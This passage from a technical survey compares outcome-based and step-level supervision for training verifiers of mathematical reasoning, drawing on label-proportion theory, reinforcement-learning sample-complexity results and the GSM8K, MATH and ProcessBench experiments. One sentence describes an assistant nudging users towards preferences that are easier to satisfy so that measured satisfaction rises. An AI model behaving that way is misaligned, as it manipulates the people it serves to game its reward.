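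A = k f − (k − 1)p = Z_j + B,

where B is random noise with mean zero that has nothing to do with step j. So A can stand in for the hidden label Z_j. If a verifier's loss on a step x is ℓ(x, 1) when the step is invalid and ℓ(x, 0) when it is valid, the corrected loss is

A · ℓ(x, 1) + (1 − A) · ℓ(x, 0).

On average this equals the loss the verifier would have had with the true step labels, for any verifier and any loss function.

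With ten steps and p = 0.05, the nine steps other than the one being labeled contain 0.45 errors on average. Every step in a solution with no errors therefore gets A = −0.45, and every step in a solution with one error gets A = 0.55. Neither value is 0 or 1, but over many solutions the labels average 0 for valid steps and 1 for invalid ones.

The variance of B is (k − 1)p(1 − p), because each of the other steps adds noise. That is 0.43 for ten steps and 2.33 for 50. A learner would need to see a step in about 43 ten-step solutions or 233 fifty-step ones to bring the standard error of its average label down to 0.1. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used a cruder version that draws a random label for each instance with probability f and then corrects it. The variance of that version grows with k².

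Each larger bag also uses more steps, so the total number of steps that the 2023 guarantee requires grows roughly as k². Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, reduced this to k for squared error and proved that no method can do better on some problems. Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, extended the improvement to other losses. They take a bag's fraction and a sum computed from the verifier's scores on that bag, subtract each one's average, and multiply the results. As bags grow, the fraction varies less and the sum varies more, and the two effects cancel. A learner then needs about as many graded bags as it would need individually labelled instances, so the grade on a 50-step solution is about as useful as one step label.

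The experiments in these papers shuffled examples into bags at random, which makes the members of a bag independent, but steps in a solution can depend on each other. In the verbal habit from the previous section, the harmless line "Let us simplify the equation" always comes with an invalid division. In a ten-step solution with that pair, the other eight steps add 0.4 errors on average, so the expected count is 1.4 and A averages 0.95 after the correction. Both the phrase and the division get this value, so the loss treats both as almost certainly invalid. Unlike a yes-or-no label, the fraction does show that only one of the two is wrong, but it cannot show which.

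Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, allow some dependence within bags by comparing bags with different fractions of positives. If one bag is 40% positive and another 10%, subtracting twice the second bag's distribution from three times the first's gives the distribution of positives. This works only if both positives and negatives look the same on average in every bag. The verbal habit breaks this condition too, because a valid step of that form appears only alongside an error.

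### If a verifier predicts the fractions well

The most direct way to use fractions is to choose the verifier whose verdicts on the steps best reproduce them. Fish and Reyzin (2020) note in *On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions* that a rule can match a single overall fraction by calling members positive at random with the right frequency, without using any information about them. Yu and colleagues ask when matching the fractions of many separate bags also makes the individual verdicts correct.

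Yu and colleagues prove that a classifier that fits the label fractions of enough training bags will also predict the fractions of new ones, and that the number of bags needed grows only with the logarithm of bag size. This result requires the bags to be independent of each other, but not the instances within them. Predicting individual labels requires further assumptions.

A classifier that predicts label fractions accurately also labels most individual members correctly if the bags are nearly pure. When at most a share η of a bag's members carry the less common label, and the predicted fraction is within ε of the true one, the classifier labels at least 1 − 2η − ε of the members correctly. For a 50-step solution with one invalid step and a perfectly predicted fraction, that is at least 96% of the steps. But a verifier could score 96% on every such solution without ever finding the error,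 by flagging one valid step instead. At the other extreme, if half the members of every bag are positive, a classifier can predict every fraction perfectly and get every individual label wrong.

The guarantee is more useful when the members of a bag are independent draws. If the classifier also calls the right share of instances positive overall, its false alarms and misses balance on average, but they cannot cancel in every bag. For a 50-step solution, a verifier that misjudges 10% of steps will typically predict a fraction that is off by about 4.5 percentage points. Good predictions of the fraction therefore rule out many wrong verdicts on individual steps. Yu and colleagues find that, when the fractions are predicted well, the smallest individual error rate that can be ruled out rises roughly in proportion to bag size, so the same accuracy on fractions guarantees less about long solutions.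 They prove a similar bound for bags whose members are picked independently from a fixed population.

### Partial credit and success rates

A final-answer check reveals at most whether the fraction of invalid steps is zero. A partial-credit mark that counted invalid steps would reveal the fraction itself, and would penalize solutions that reach the right answer despite errors, such as the face-mask solution. But a grader who counts the invalid steps has already found them, and could label each one with little extra effort.

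Kinds of partial credit that are easier to collect do not measure the fraction of steps that are correct. If a program passes eight of ten tests, its score of 0.8 is not the fraction of its lines that are correct. Even when invalid steps are counted accurately, the fraction of steps that are invalid depends on how the solution is divided, because splitting a valid step in two lowers that fraction without removing any error.

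The share of sampled solutions that succeed is also a proportion, but of solutions rather than steps. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30 of 100 attempts, each ten steps long, and any invalid step makes an attempt fail. If each failed attempt contains one invalid step, 7% of all steps are invalid. If every step in the failed attempts is invalid, 70% are. The success rate is 30% in both cases. It also contains less information than the 100 outcome labels, because it doesn't show which attempts failed.

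## Reinforcement-learning theory: how much data outcome-only learning needs

Reinforcement-learning theory accounts for the order of the steps in a solution, which the last two sections ignored. A learner starts in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state, and repeats this for H steps. H is called the horizon and is the T of the earlier formulas. For a language model, the state is the problem plus the partial solution, the action is the next step, and the policy, which is the rule for choosing actions, is the model. Each action earns a reward. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the total reward it earns on average.

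The learner sees the reward for every action under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) argues that outcome supervision doesn't need far more data when solutions are long, contrary to the usual view at the time. Later papers describe settings where it does. The papers disagree because they differ on what counts as a state and what the learner is supposed to find out.

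### Fitting step rewards to their total

Their method is ordinary least squares. Take a set ℛ of candidate reward functions, each of which gives a number to every step, and choose the one whose step rewards come closest to adding up to the observed totals:

r̂ = the r in ℛ that minimises Σ (r_1 + … + r_H − R)²,

where R is a solution's observed total and the outer sum runs over half of the solutions in the data. The learner then uses r̂ to fill in step rewards for the other half and hands the result to any algorithm built for process supervision.

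With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards misjudge the value of a policy π by at most about

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|ℛ|/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of solutions used for the fit and |ℛ| is the number of candidates. C, the coverage coefficient, compares π with the policy that produced the data. For each state and action, divide the probability that π gets there by the probability that the data-producing policy does. C is the largest of these ratios. If it stays the same, doubling the length of the solutions multiplies the data needed by at most eight.

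Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, the state is the number of choices made so far, and the data come from a policy that chooses by coin toss. A new policy always goes left. Half of the data goes left at each choice, so C = 2. But only about one run in a million goes left all 20 times, so a cruder analysis that compares whole runs would replace the 2 with about a million.

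The smaller coefficient is enough because different runs can pass through the same state. Suppose two beginnings lead to the same state and two endings continue from it. If the data contain all four combinations and the fitted rewards give the right total for each, then each ending must have an error that cancels any error in the first beginning. Both endings therefore have the same error, and by the same reasoning, so do both beginnings. The fitted rewards thus still give the right total for a policy that prefers a combination that was rare in the data.

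Even with process supervision, the worst case requires data proportional to C. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder, up to factors polynomial in H, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Those factors can be large, though. When they adapt an existing algorithm to learn from total rewards, without capping the total at 1, their bound on the data needed grows by a factor of H³, which is 125,000 for 50 steps. These are only upper bounds, so the actual increase may be smaller.

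### Different step rewards with the same totals

The theorem limits the error in J(π), which is an average of totals. It does not limit the error in any single step's reward.

To see why, take any step rewards r_t that add up to the right totals. Take also any function Φ that gives a number to each partial solution, with Φ = 0 for the bare problem and for every finished solution. Now define

r′_t = r_t + Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_(t−1)),

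where s_t is the partial solution after step t. When we add these up over a solution, every Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last, which are zero. So r′ has the same total as r on every solution anyone could write, and no amount of outcome data can separate the two. If Φ(s_t) is minus the reward collected so far, r′ puts the entire total on the last step and gives zero to all the others.

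The table compares two four-step solutions that share their first two steps. One makes a fatal error in step 3, while the other makes no errors and succeeds. In every row, the values sum to 0 for the failed solution and 1 for the successful one.

| Rule for rewarding steps | Failed solution, steps 1–4 | Successful solution, steps 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the first error | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
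| Put everything on the last step | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Reward changes in success probability | 0.6, 0.2, −0.8, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Penalise step 2 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0 |

The reward function in the last row penalises a valid step and does not penalise the error, yet it fits the outcomes as well as the one in the first row. Step labels are unidentifiable here for the same reason as before, with sums in place of bags. Restricting ℛ to reward functions like the one in the first row would avoid the problem, but then the notion of validity would come from whoever chose ℛ.

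Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that controlling the totals cannot rule out step errors that are equal in size and opposite in sign. This does not matter for their purpose, because a policy's value depends only on totals.

### Rewarding progress

All entries in the third row of the table except the first are advantages in the reinforcement-learning sense. If a policy μ finishes the solution, the advantage of step t is q_t − q_(t−1), the change in the probability of success. The success probability q_t is the step's Q-value. Researchers use both advantages and Q-values as substitutes for step labels.

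Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that, for any policy μ, the policy π that maximises the expected sum of μ's advantages also has the highest value. Over a whole solution, the advantages add up to the outcome minus μ's probability of success at the start. Averaged over π's solutions, this equals J(π) − J(μ), where J is a policy's value, and J(μ) doesn't depend on π. The result doesn't hold for μ's Q-function, because adding up Q-values counts the chance of success again at every step.

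Their counterexample has two steps. The first opening leads to a score of 1 if the solver finishes well and 0 if not. The second leads to 2/3 or 1/2. The policy μ takes the first opening and finishes badly from either. (Because these scores aren't pass or fail, Q is the expected score here.)

| | Opening 1, finished well | Opening 2, finished well |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sum of Q-functions | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
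| Sum of advantages | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-functions picks the second opening and loses a third of a point. When solutions can vary in length, summing Q-functions also rewards padding. A redundant step written while the success probability is 0.9 adds another 0.9 to the sum, although its advantage is zero.

The paper calls the advantage an optimal process reward model. It is optimal for getting right answers, but it is a poor guide to whether a step is valid. In the fraction example from the first section, the invalid crossing-out has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, the largest of any step in the solution.

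### When the state is the whole text

The proof of the coverage bound relies on trajectories that begin differently reaching the same state, as when a robot reaches one position by different routes. A partial solution in text contains its own history, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same state.

If the state in the left-or-right example records every past choice, only one run in a million reaches the state where the new policy ends up, so C rises from 2 to about a million. In general, when the last state contains the whole run, coverage of states and actions is the same as coverage of whole runs, and the theorem no longer improves on the cruder analysis.

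Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this only in passing, while discussing direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of ranked answers. They write that for language models that add one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the one coefficient "essentially reduces" to the other, and they name robotics as a field where their bound does improve on earlier ones. The abstract presents the result as relevant to reasoning in language models and mentions only standard coverage assumptions.

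The two kinds of supervision are still formally equivalent, because the worst case for process supervision depends on the same C. But both learners in this comparison need an astronomical amount of data, and neither resembles a neural network, which can apply what it learned from one partial solution to another that is worded differently.

The size of C depends on how the verifier is used. If it scores solutions by the same model that wrote its training data, C is 1. With best-of-N, C is at most N, because picking one of N samples can make any particular solution at most N times as likely. C can be much larger in reinforcement learning, because after thousands of updates a model may routinely write solutions that the original model would almost never have produced.

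### An outcome that hides its parts

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data. It proves that outcome supervision needs data that grows as H³ times the "coverability" of the task, which is the value of C under the best possible choice of data. This may not help for text, because twenty free binary choices lead to about a million different final texts, and any source of data must produce at least one of them less than once in a million runs.

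They also show that ambiguous step rewards can cause lasting errors when a learner acts on them. Suppose the first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for option 1 or 0.19 for option 2. As long as the learner has only tried option 2, a different set of rewards fits the data equally well, in which the first step earns nothing and the second earns 0.38 for option 1 or 0.39 for option 2. A learner that adopts these rewards rates option 2 higher, so it never tries option 1 and never corrects the error. The loss is only 0.01, but more data won't remove it. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the rewards and the estimates of future value together.

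Their main negative result is a two-step task in which outcome supervision needs exponentially more data. The learner picks a direction in d-dimensional space from a list of candidates, one of which, v, is the secret target. Let x be the alignment between its choice and v, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. The average rewards are

first step: (x + 1 + max(0, x − 2/3)) / 3

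second step: (1 − x) / 3.

The x in the first reward cancels the −x in the second. Since no two candidates have an alignment above 2/3, the leftover term is zero unless the learner has picked v itself.

| Alignment x | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

A learner that sees the step rewards can locate v because the second reward falls steadily as the choice gets closer to v. About d²/ε² attempts get it within ε of the best value. A learner that sees only the total gets 0.67 for every wrong choice, so it must try the candidates one at a time. The number of candidates can be exponential in d, so this learner can need e^Ω(d) attempts. For d = 100, the construction allows about 640 million candidates, while d² is 10,000.

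This doesn't contradict the earlier equivalence. With 640 million possible first moves, C is also enormous, so the coverage bound permits outcome-only learning to need an exponential amount of data. Process supervision avoids that here because the step rewards follow a simple pattern that is lost when they are added up. Chen and colleagues designed the task to have this property, and it is unclear how often real reasoning has anything similar. The nearest analogue may be a solution with two sign errors that someone marking the steps would see but that leave the answer unchanged.

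### How far back an outcome reaches

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asks how much an outcome reveals about step t when H − t more steps follow. Emadi defines states by meaning rather than wording, so "therefore x = 5" and "thus x equals 5" lead to the same state.

Suppose step t is either valid or contains an error, and the two cases lead to different distributions, P and Q, over the next state. Emadi measures the difference by the chi-squared divergence, Σ (P − Q)²/Q, and writes it as Δ². Each later step blurs the difference, because solutions in different states can move on to the same one. If every step leaves at most a fraction η of the divergence, then at most

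η^(H−t) × Δ²

of it remains in the outcomes. Distinguishing the two cases from outcomes takes roughly one solution divided by this number. So n solutions can reach back at most about

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps, a distance that Emadi calls the critical horizon.

For example, if a solution is either on track or off track and each step switches it with probability p, then η = (1 − 2p)². An η of 0.85 corresponds to a switching probability of about 4% per step, and 0.90 to about 2.6%.

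With n = 10,000 and Δ² = 0.2, ln(nΔ²) = ln(2,000) = 7.60. Dividing this by ln(1/η) gives 47 steps at η = 0.85 and 72 at η = 0.90. Emadi applies these numbers to a semiconductor line with 50 stages, where a test at the end of the line could be enough at η = 0.90 but not at η = 0.85. At η = 0.85, doubling n adds only about four steps, and reaching back 100 steps would take about 57 million solutions.

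The earlier sections' assumption that every error is fatal is a one-way version of this, since a solution can leave the track but never return. With a 5% error rate, η is at most 0.95. The first of 50 steps has 49 steps after it, and η^49 is at most 0.95^49, or about 0.08, which is also the value of γ in Doran and Ray's condition.

Labeling an occasional step restarts the signal's decay. For 100-step solutions with η = 0.85 and the same n and Δ², two evenly spaced labels put every step within 34 steps of the next label or the outcome, inside the 47-step horizon. Emadi proves that even spacing is best when η is the same at every step. If η varies, the labels should be closer together where the signal fades fastest.

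The bound limits verifiers less than it appears to. Emadi's definition of outcome supervision lets the learner read the whole solution, but the statistical test in the proof uses only the outcomes. A verifier that reads the steps can learn from short solutions, or from the last steps of long ones, that dividing by zero leads to wrong answers. It can then recognise the same error 80 steps before the end. The bound is therefore an obstacle mainly for errors that occur only early in long solutions.

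Emadi tested the decay itself only on artificial chains with ten states. With η = 0.7 and 1,000 outcomes per case, a simple classifier identified a step's state 89% of the time from one step away, but did no better than chance from about 23 steps away, compared with the 26 given by the formula. Nobody in this literature appears to have measured η for language models, and its value would depend on how finely one defines a meaning.

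The experiments with a language model used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and concerned other parts of the theory. One tested whether parallel samples help. If W attempts from the same starting point have outcomes with pairwise correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent attempts, which can never exceed 1/ρ. On GSM8K the correlation was about 0.49, and 16 attempts per problem were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Since the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, Emadi concludes that parallel sampling cannot replace step labels in long solutions.

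However, one model's attempts at a given problem are independent if they are sampled independently. The 0.49 most likely arises because some problems are easy and others hard. It limits how much can be learned about problems in general from repeated attempts. When estimating the success probability of a single partial solution, 16 independent completions still count as 16 independent samples.

The other GSM8K experiment used an automated check for numerical consistency to score the steps of 50 solutions. Eight solutions had wrong answers even though at least 80% of their steps passed, and in six of these every step passed. Emadi argues that adding up step scores rewards the wrong thing, because a model that gets 99% of its steps right averages 99 valid steps in 100 but has only a 37% chance of getting all 100 right. The arithmetic is correct, but the six perfect scores are poor evidence for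 the argument, because the check could not detect a badly set-up problem or a wrongly copied final answer.

### Labels that mark the first error

Step labels make the theory much simpler. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that learn from solutions marked with the position of the first error, if there is one. The verifier must find the first error in new solutions, as in ProcessBench.

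Suppose there are K candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and the learner picks any candidate that makes no mistake on the training data. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of solutions survives n of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. There are at most K such candidates, so

n = (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε

solutions are enough to eliminate all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 337 solutions, however long they are. For infinite classes, Balcan and colleagues replace ln K with the class's VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns of verdicts it can produce, multiplied by the logarithm of the maximum length. Going from ten steps to 50 increases that term by only 70%.

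The same argument works for outcome labels if the answer is right exactly when every step is valid. Each candidate predicts failure whenever it flags a step, and any candidate that gets an outcome wrong is discarded. After 337 solutions, the remaining candidates will very probably predict outcomes with at most 5% error. Outcome labels therefore don't require more solutions here, but the candidates that remain are different. A verifier that flags only the last line of every failed solution fits any number of outcome labels, whereas a first-error label rules it out at the first solution with an error before the last line.

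Even with first-error labels, the guarantee covers only solutions from the same source as the training data. Balcan and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer applies if a model uses the verifier's feedback to revise a solution until it is accepted. Even without revision, repeated attempts make a wrong acceptance more likely. If a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the solutions to a problem that the model cannot solve, it will accept at least one of 100 independent attempts 63% of the time.

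They therefore define a stricter goal, a verifier that accepts no faulty solution on most problems. If each training problem comes with a small, complete set of reference solutions, the data needed still grows with the logarithm of K. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees only one at random, the data needed can grow in proportion to K. Keeping only solutions with right answers provides at best this second kind of data, and some of those solutions will contain invalid steps.

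### Polynomial or exponential?

The amount of data outcome supervision needs grows polynomially with length in one theorem and exponentially in another. Emadi attributes the difference to coverage, which becomes so large in long reasoning that the polynomial result no longer applies. This holds if the state is the whole text, but it can't be the full explanation because it fails for Emadi's own ten-state chains. At η = 0.7, every state in them has at least a 1.6% chance of occurring at each step, so coverage of the states stays below 62 at any length, yet the signal still decays exponentially.

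The two theorems can both hold there because they concern different quantities. In the example of the solution that is on or off track, with η = 0.85 and 60 steps remaining, being off track changes the chance of a right answer by 0.8 percentage points. Because such a step hardly affects outcomes, they provide almost no information about it, and a learner that misjudges it loses almost no value. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie bound this loss of value, but a small loss doesn't show that the learner can tell whether the step was valid. The face-mask solution is the extreme case, where the invalid step has no effect on the answer.

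The definition of a state affects the two results in opposite ways. If a state is the meaning of a partial solution, different beginnings can merge into the same state, which improves coverage but erases the evidence of which beginning it was. If a state is the full text, nothing merges, so η can equal 1 and Emadi's bound no longer implies any decay, but coverage becomes hopelessly poor. A trained verifier falls between these extremes, depending on which partial solutions it treats as alike.

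## Outcome-trained verifiers compared with human step labels

The theorems describe what a learner can find out from outcome labels in the worst case. A real verifier could do better because it already knows some mathematics from earlier training. We can check this directly by training a verifier on outcome labels and comparing its scores with human step labels, as Uesato and colleagues did in 2022. Their result is the main source of the hope that outcome labels are enough.

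The experiments used GSM8K and a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate the human-written solutions to the training problems. It then wrote 96 solutions to each problem, nearly 700,000 in all, and a program compared the final answers with the reference answers. The outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learned to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Every step therefore carried its solution's outcome label, including valid steps in solutions that reached a wrong answer.

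People marked the first major mistake in 162 other solutions, which had 913 steps in total. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. Although the ORM was trained on outcome labels, it agreed with these human step labels more often (85% of steps) than with the outcome labels (77%).

Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than solving the problem internally and comparing answers. On this view, the ORM learned to check steps because that was the simplest way to predict the outcome.

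### What the higher agreement shows

The table covers two hypothetical ten-step solutions, one with no errors and one that fails because of a mistake in step 7. It shows how many of the 20 labels of each kind three simple scorers would match.

| Scorer | Step labels matched | Outcome labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| Marks steps incorrect from the mistake onwards | 20 | 14 |
| Marks every step correct | 16 | 10 |
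| Marks every step of the failed solution incorrect | 14 | 20 |

In the failed solution, the first scorer matches all ten step labels but only four outcome labels, because it accepts six steps that the outcome labels mark "incorrect". An excellent predictor of success would do the same, because a right answer is still likely after six sound steps and the estimate should fall only when the mistake appears. So we cannot tell from the gap between 85% and 77% whether the ORM estimates the probability of success or judges validity.

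Even the second scorer, which marks every step correct, agrees more with the step labels than with the outcome labels. The third scorer agrees more with the outcome labels, but to do so it must predict at step 1 that step 7 will be wrong. The gap therefore mostly shows that the ORM could not predict mistakes before they happened. The 85% is more impressive if fewer of the 913 steps came before any mistake, since a scorer that marks every step correct would match the labels on all of those.

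Uesato and colleagues partly answer this objection in an appendix, where they repeat the comparison on the last step only, when there are no later steps to predict. The two kinds of label then differ only if a solution reaches the right answer by wrong steps. They report slightly higher agreement on the last step in every comparison, and the ORM still agreed more with the step labels than with the outcome labels. It must therefore have rejected more than half of the solutions that reached the right answer after a wrong step.

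This is better evidence, but it rests on few cases. In the same model's solutions to test problems, about 11% of those with right answers contained a wrong step. At that rate, even if all 162 solutions had right answers, the two kinds of label would differ on only about 18, and in each of those the step label would be "incorrect" and the outcome label "correct". An ORM that leans towards "incorrect" when unsure would therefore produce the same result.

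### Choosing among solutions with the same answer

The study's reranking experiment is more convincing. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions. Majority voting takes the most common final answer and picks a random solution that reaches it. Reranking adds up the verifier's scores for each final answer, takes the answer with the highest total, and picks the highest-scoring solution that reaches it. Two raters then looked for mistakes in 200 of the chosen solutions with correct final answers. The trace error is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

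In the table, the first trace-error figure is the average over the two raters. The range runs from the share of traces in which both raters found an error to the share in which at least one did.

| What the model learned from | Choice of solution | Trace error | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
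| Human-written solutions | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Its own solutions with high ORM scores | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |

When the ORM chose the solutions, trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4%, or from about 23 solutions in 200 to about nine. A verifier that only checked final answers could not do this, because it would score solutions with the same answer equally. The ORM's scores must therefore also depend on something correlated with sound steps. Easier problems do not explain the drop, because the ORM also got more final answers right, so its sample probably included harder problems.

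A predictor of success could still behave this way. If it cannot work out the answer itself, a visible slip is evidence that the answer is wrong, so a solution without slips gets a higher score. The experiment therefore shows that an ORM can pick up signs of invalid steps when such steps usually lead to wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether the ORM responds to the slips themselves or to clumsy wording that tends to accompany them.

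The PRM's figure of 3.5% is only about two solutions in 200 better than the ORM's. Uesato and colleagues started that PRM from the trained ORM, then trained it on the human step labels at a very low learning rate. The comparison therefore measures how much 9,856 step labels improve an existing ORM, and on grade-school problems the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The ORM in those rows also had some indirect help from people, because it started from a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The last three rows have almost none of that help. The model saw only five worked examples in its prompt, then trained on solutions it had written itself. When it trained on every solution with a right answer, it also learned from those with wrong steps, and trace error was still 12.4% even with an ORM choosing the final solution. When it trained instead on the solutions that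 an ORM scored highest, trace error fell to 5.5%. That ORM started from the base model and learned only from outcome labels, so this result is the study's best evidence that process supervision can be recovered from them.

All these figures depend on labels that people found hard to give. The two raters agreed on 87% of solutions with right answers, but most of that agreement was over solutions with nothing wrong. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was only 0.34, compared with about 0.92 for the first error in the training solutions. The researchers explain that a failed solution often has a clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution with the right answer can be a matter of judgement. In one published example, a rater faulted a sound solution because it had a blank step before the answer.

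### Why grade-school mathematics is a favourable case

Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising from their result and gave two conditions it may depend on. One is that wrong steps rarely lead to the right answer. A GSM8K answer is a whole number, and a solution that multiplies where it should add will seldom reach it by luck. On yes-or-no questions, a worthless argument reaches the right answer, and is therefore labelled "correct", about half the time.

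The other condition is that the answer is harder for the verifier to compute without the written steps than with them. If the verifier can solve the problem unaided, it can compare its own answer with the solution's last line and ignore the steps. A stronger verifier therefore relies less on the steps of an easy problem, and the 2022 result may not carry over to one that can solve GSM8K problems without them.

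Outside mathematics, a bad step can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant nudges its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. An ORM trained on the users' reported satisfaction would correctly learn that nudging predicts success. The researchers expected outcome training to improve the quality of steps more in mathematics than in other domains, because mathematical mistakes usually make the outcome worse.

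### Three kinds of label on the same solutions

Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, instead of grade-school problems, and far more step labels. Their large verifiers, built on GPT-4, chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. They also tested the verifiers on recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution had the right answer.

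| Test | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 72.4 | 78.2 | 69.6 |
| AP Calculus | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10/12 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |

The ORM did worse than majority voting, which requires no verifier, on all three AP exams, though each exam has only 45 to 60 questions. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of candidates grew, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong solution that the ORM scores highly. The PRM's accuracy did not fall on the same candidates.

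The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so the difference in their scores could come from the choice of solutions as well as from the labels. The ORM's training set had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem and was about ten times larger than the PRM's. The PRM's set consisted mainly of wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had scored highly.

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, whose pretraining had used about 200 times less computing power. Human labels for so many solutions would have cost too much, so the large PRM acted as the judge. The researchers drew between one and 200 solutions per problem and trained three kinds of verifier on exactly the same solutions:

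- a PRM, with the judge's verdict on each step up to the first error;
- an ORM, with the label "correct" if the judge accepted every step;
- an ORM, with the label "correct" if the final answer matched the reference.

Each verifier then picked one of 500 candidate solutions per problem. The PRM picked a correct solution for the most problems at every amount of training data. The ORM trained on the judge's labels came second, noticeably ahead of the ORM trained on final-answer labels.

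The gap between the two ORMs reflects how much a better whole-solution label helps. Lightman and colleagues attribute it to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong steps, which the judge rejects and a final-answer check accepts. Strikingly, the ORM trained to predict final-answer correctness did worse than the one trained on the judge's labels, even though the test measures final-answer correctness. If some solutions labelled correct contain bad reasoning, a verifier trained on them learns weaker rules for recognising right answers too.

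Yet even with cleaner labels and 200 solutions per problem, the ORM still performed worse than the PRM. Under the judge's labels, a solution is correct exactly when every step is, so the product rule D = Y_1 × … × Y_T holds by construction, and no solution counts as correct despite a harmless or repaired error. The curves don't show whether the ORM would catch up with far more data.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to credit assignment, the problem of working out which step made a solution fail. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so one more "incorrect" label adds little, as in the earlier 50-step example. Part of the gap may also come from how the verifiers score a solution, since the PRM multiplies its scores for all the steps while the ORM gives a single score at the end.

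The experiment shows less about step validity than the paper's title suggests, because it ranks verifiers by the final answers they select and does not test whether the ORMs could find the first error. The judge was also a model that made mistakes, and a PRM that copies its verdict on each step learns more from it than an ORM that gets one verdict per solution.

Lightman and colleagues suggest that the amounts of data explain why step labels made so little difference on GSM8K. In their own curves, a small number of step-labelled solutions does about as well as a large number of outcome-labelled ones, and the 2022 study had 1,560 step-labelled solutions and nearly 700,000 outcome-labelled ones. Lightman and colleagues also used harder problems, on which outcome labels are less reliable.

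### How often right answers come from wrong steps

The two studies disagree about how often wrong steps lead to right answers in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues thought this was rare. Lightman and colleagues thought that MATH arguably exaggerates the problem, so they preferred the judge's labels as the fairer version of outcome supervision. The human annotations in ProcessBench suggest that both were partly right, because the rate depends heavily on problem difficulty.

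Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for each of the benchmark's four parts, so the rates among right answers can be read directly. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are the two parts with olympiad-level problems. The last row was calculated from their counts.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with right answers | 200 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
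| Of these, with an invalid step | 7 | 94 | 161 | 259 |
| Share | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| Highest F1 if a verifier accepts every right answer | 98.3 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 79.4 |

On Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions with correct answers contained at least one invalid step. This rate rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the others.

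The last row assumes a verifier that finds the first error in every solution with a wrong answer but accepts every solution with a right one, as the product rule implies. On Omni-MATH it would catch the error in 500 of 759 faulty solutions, or 66%, and accept all the fault-free ones, for an F1 of 79.4. Its average score over the four parts would be 88.8. An outcome-trained verifier can exceed this ceiling only if it rejects steps that were labeled correct in its training data, for instance because similar steps led to wrong answers in other solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step annotations are still particularly important on this benchmark.

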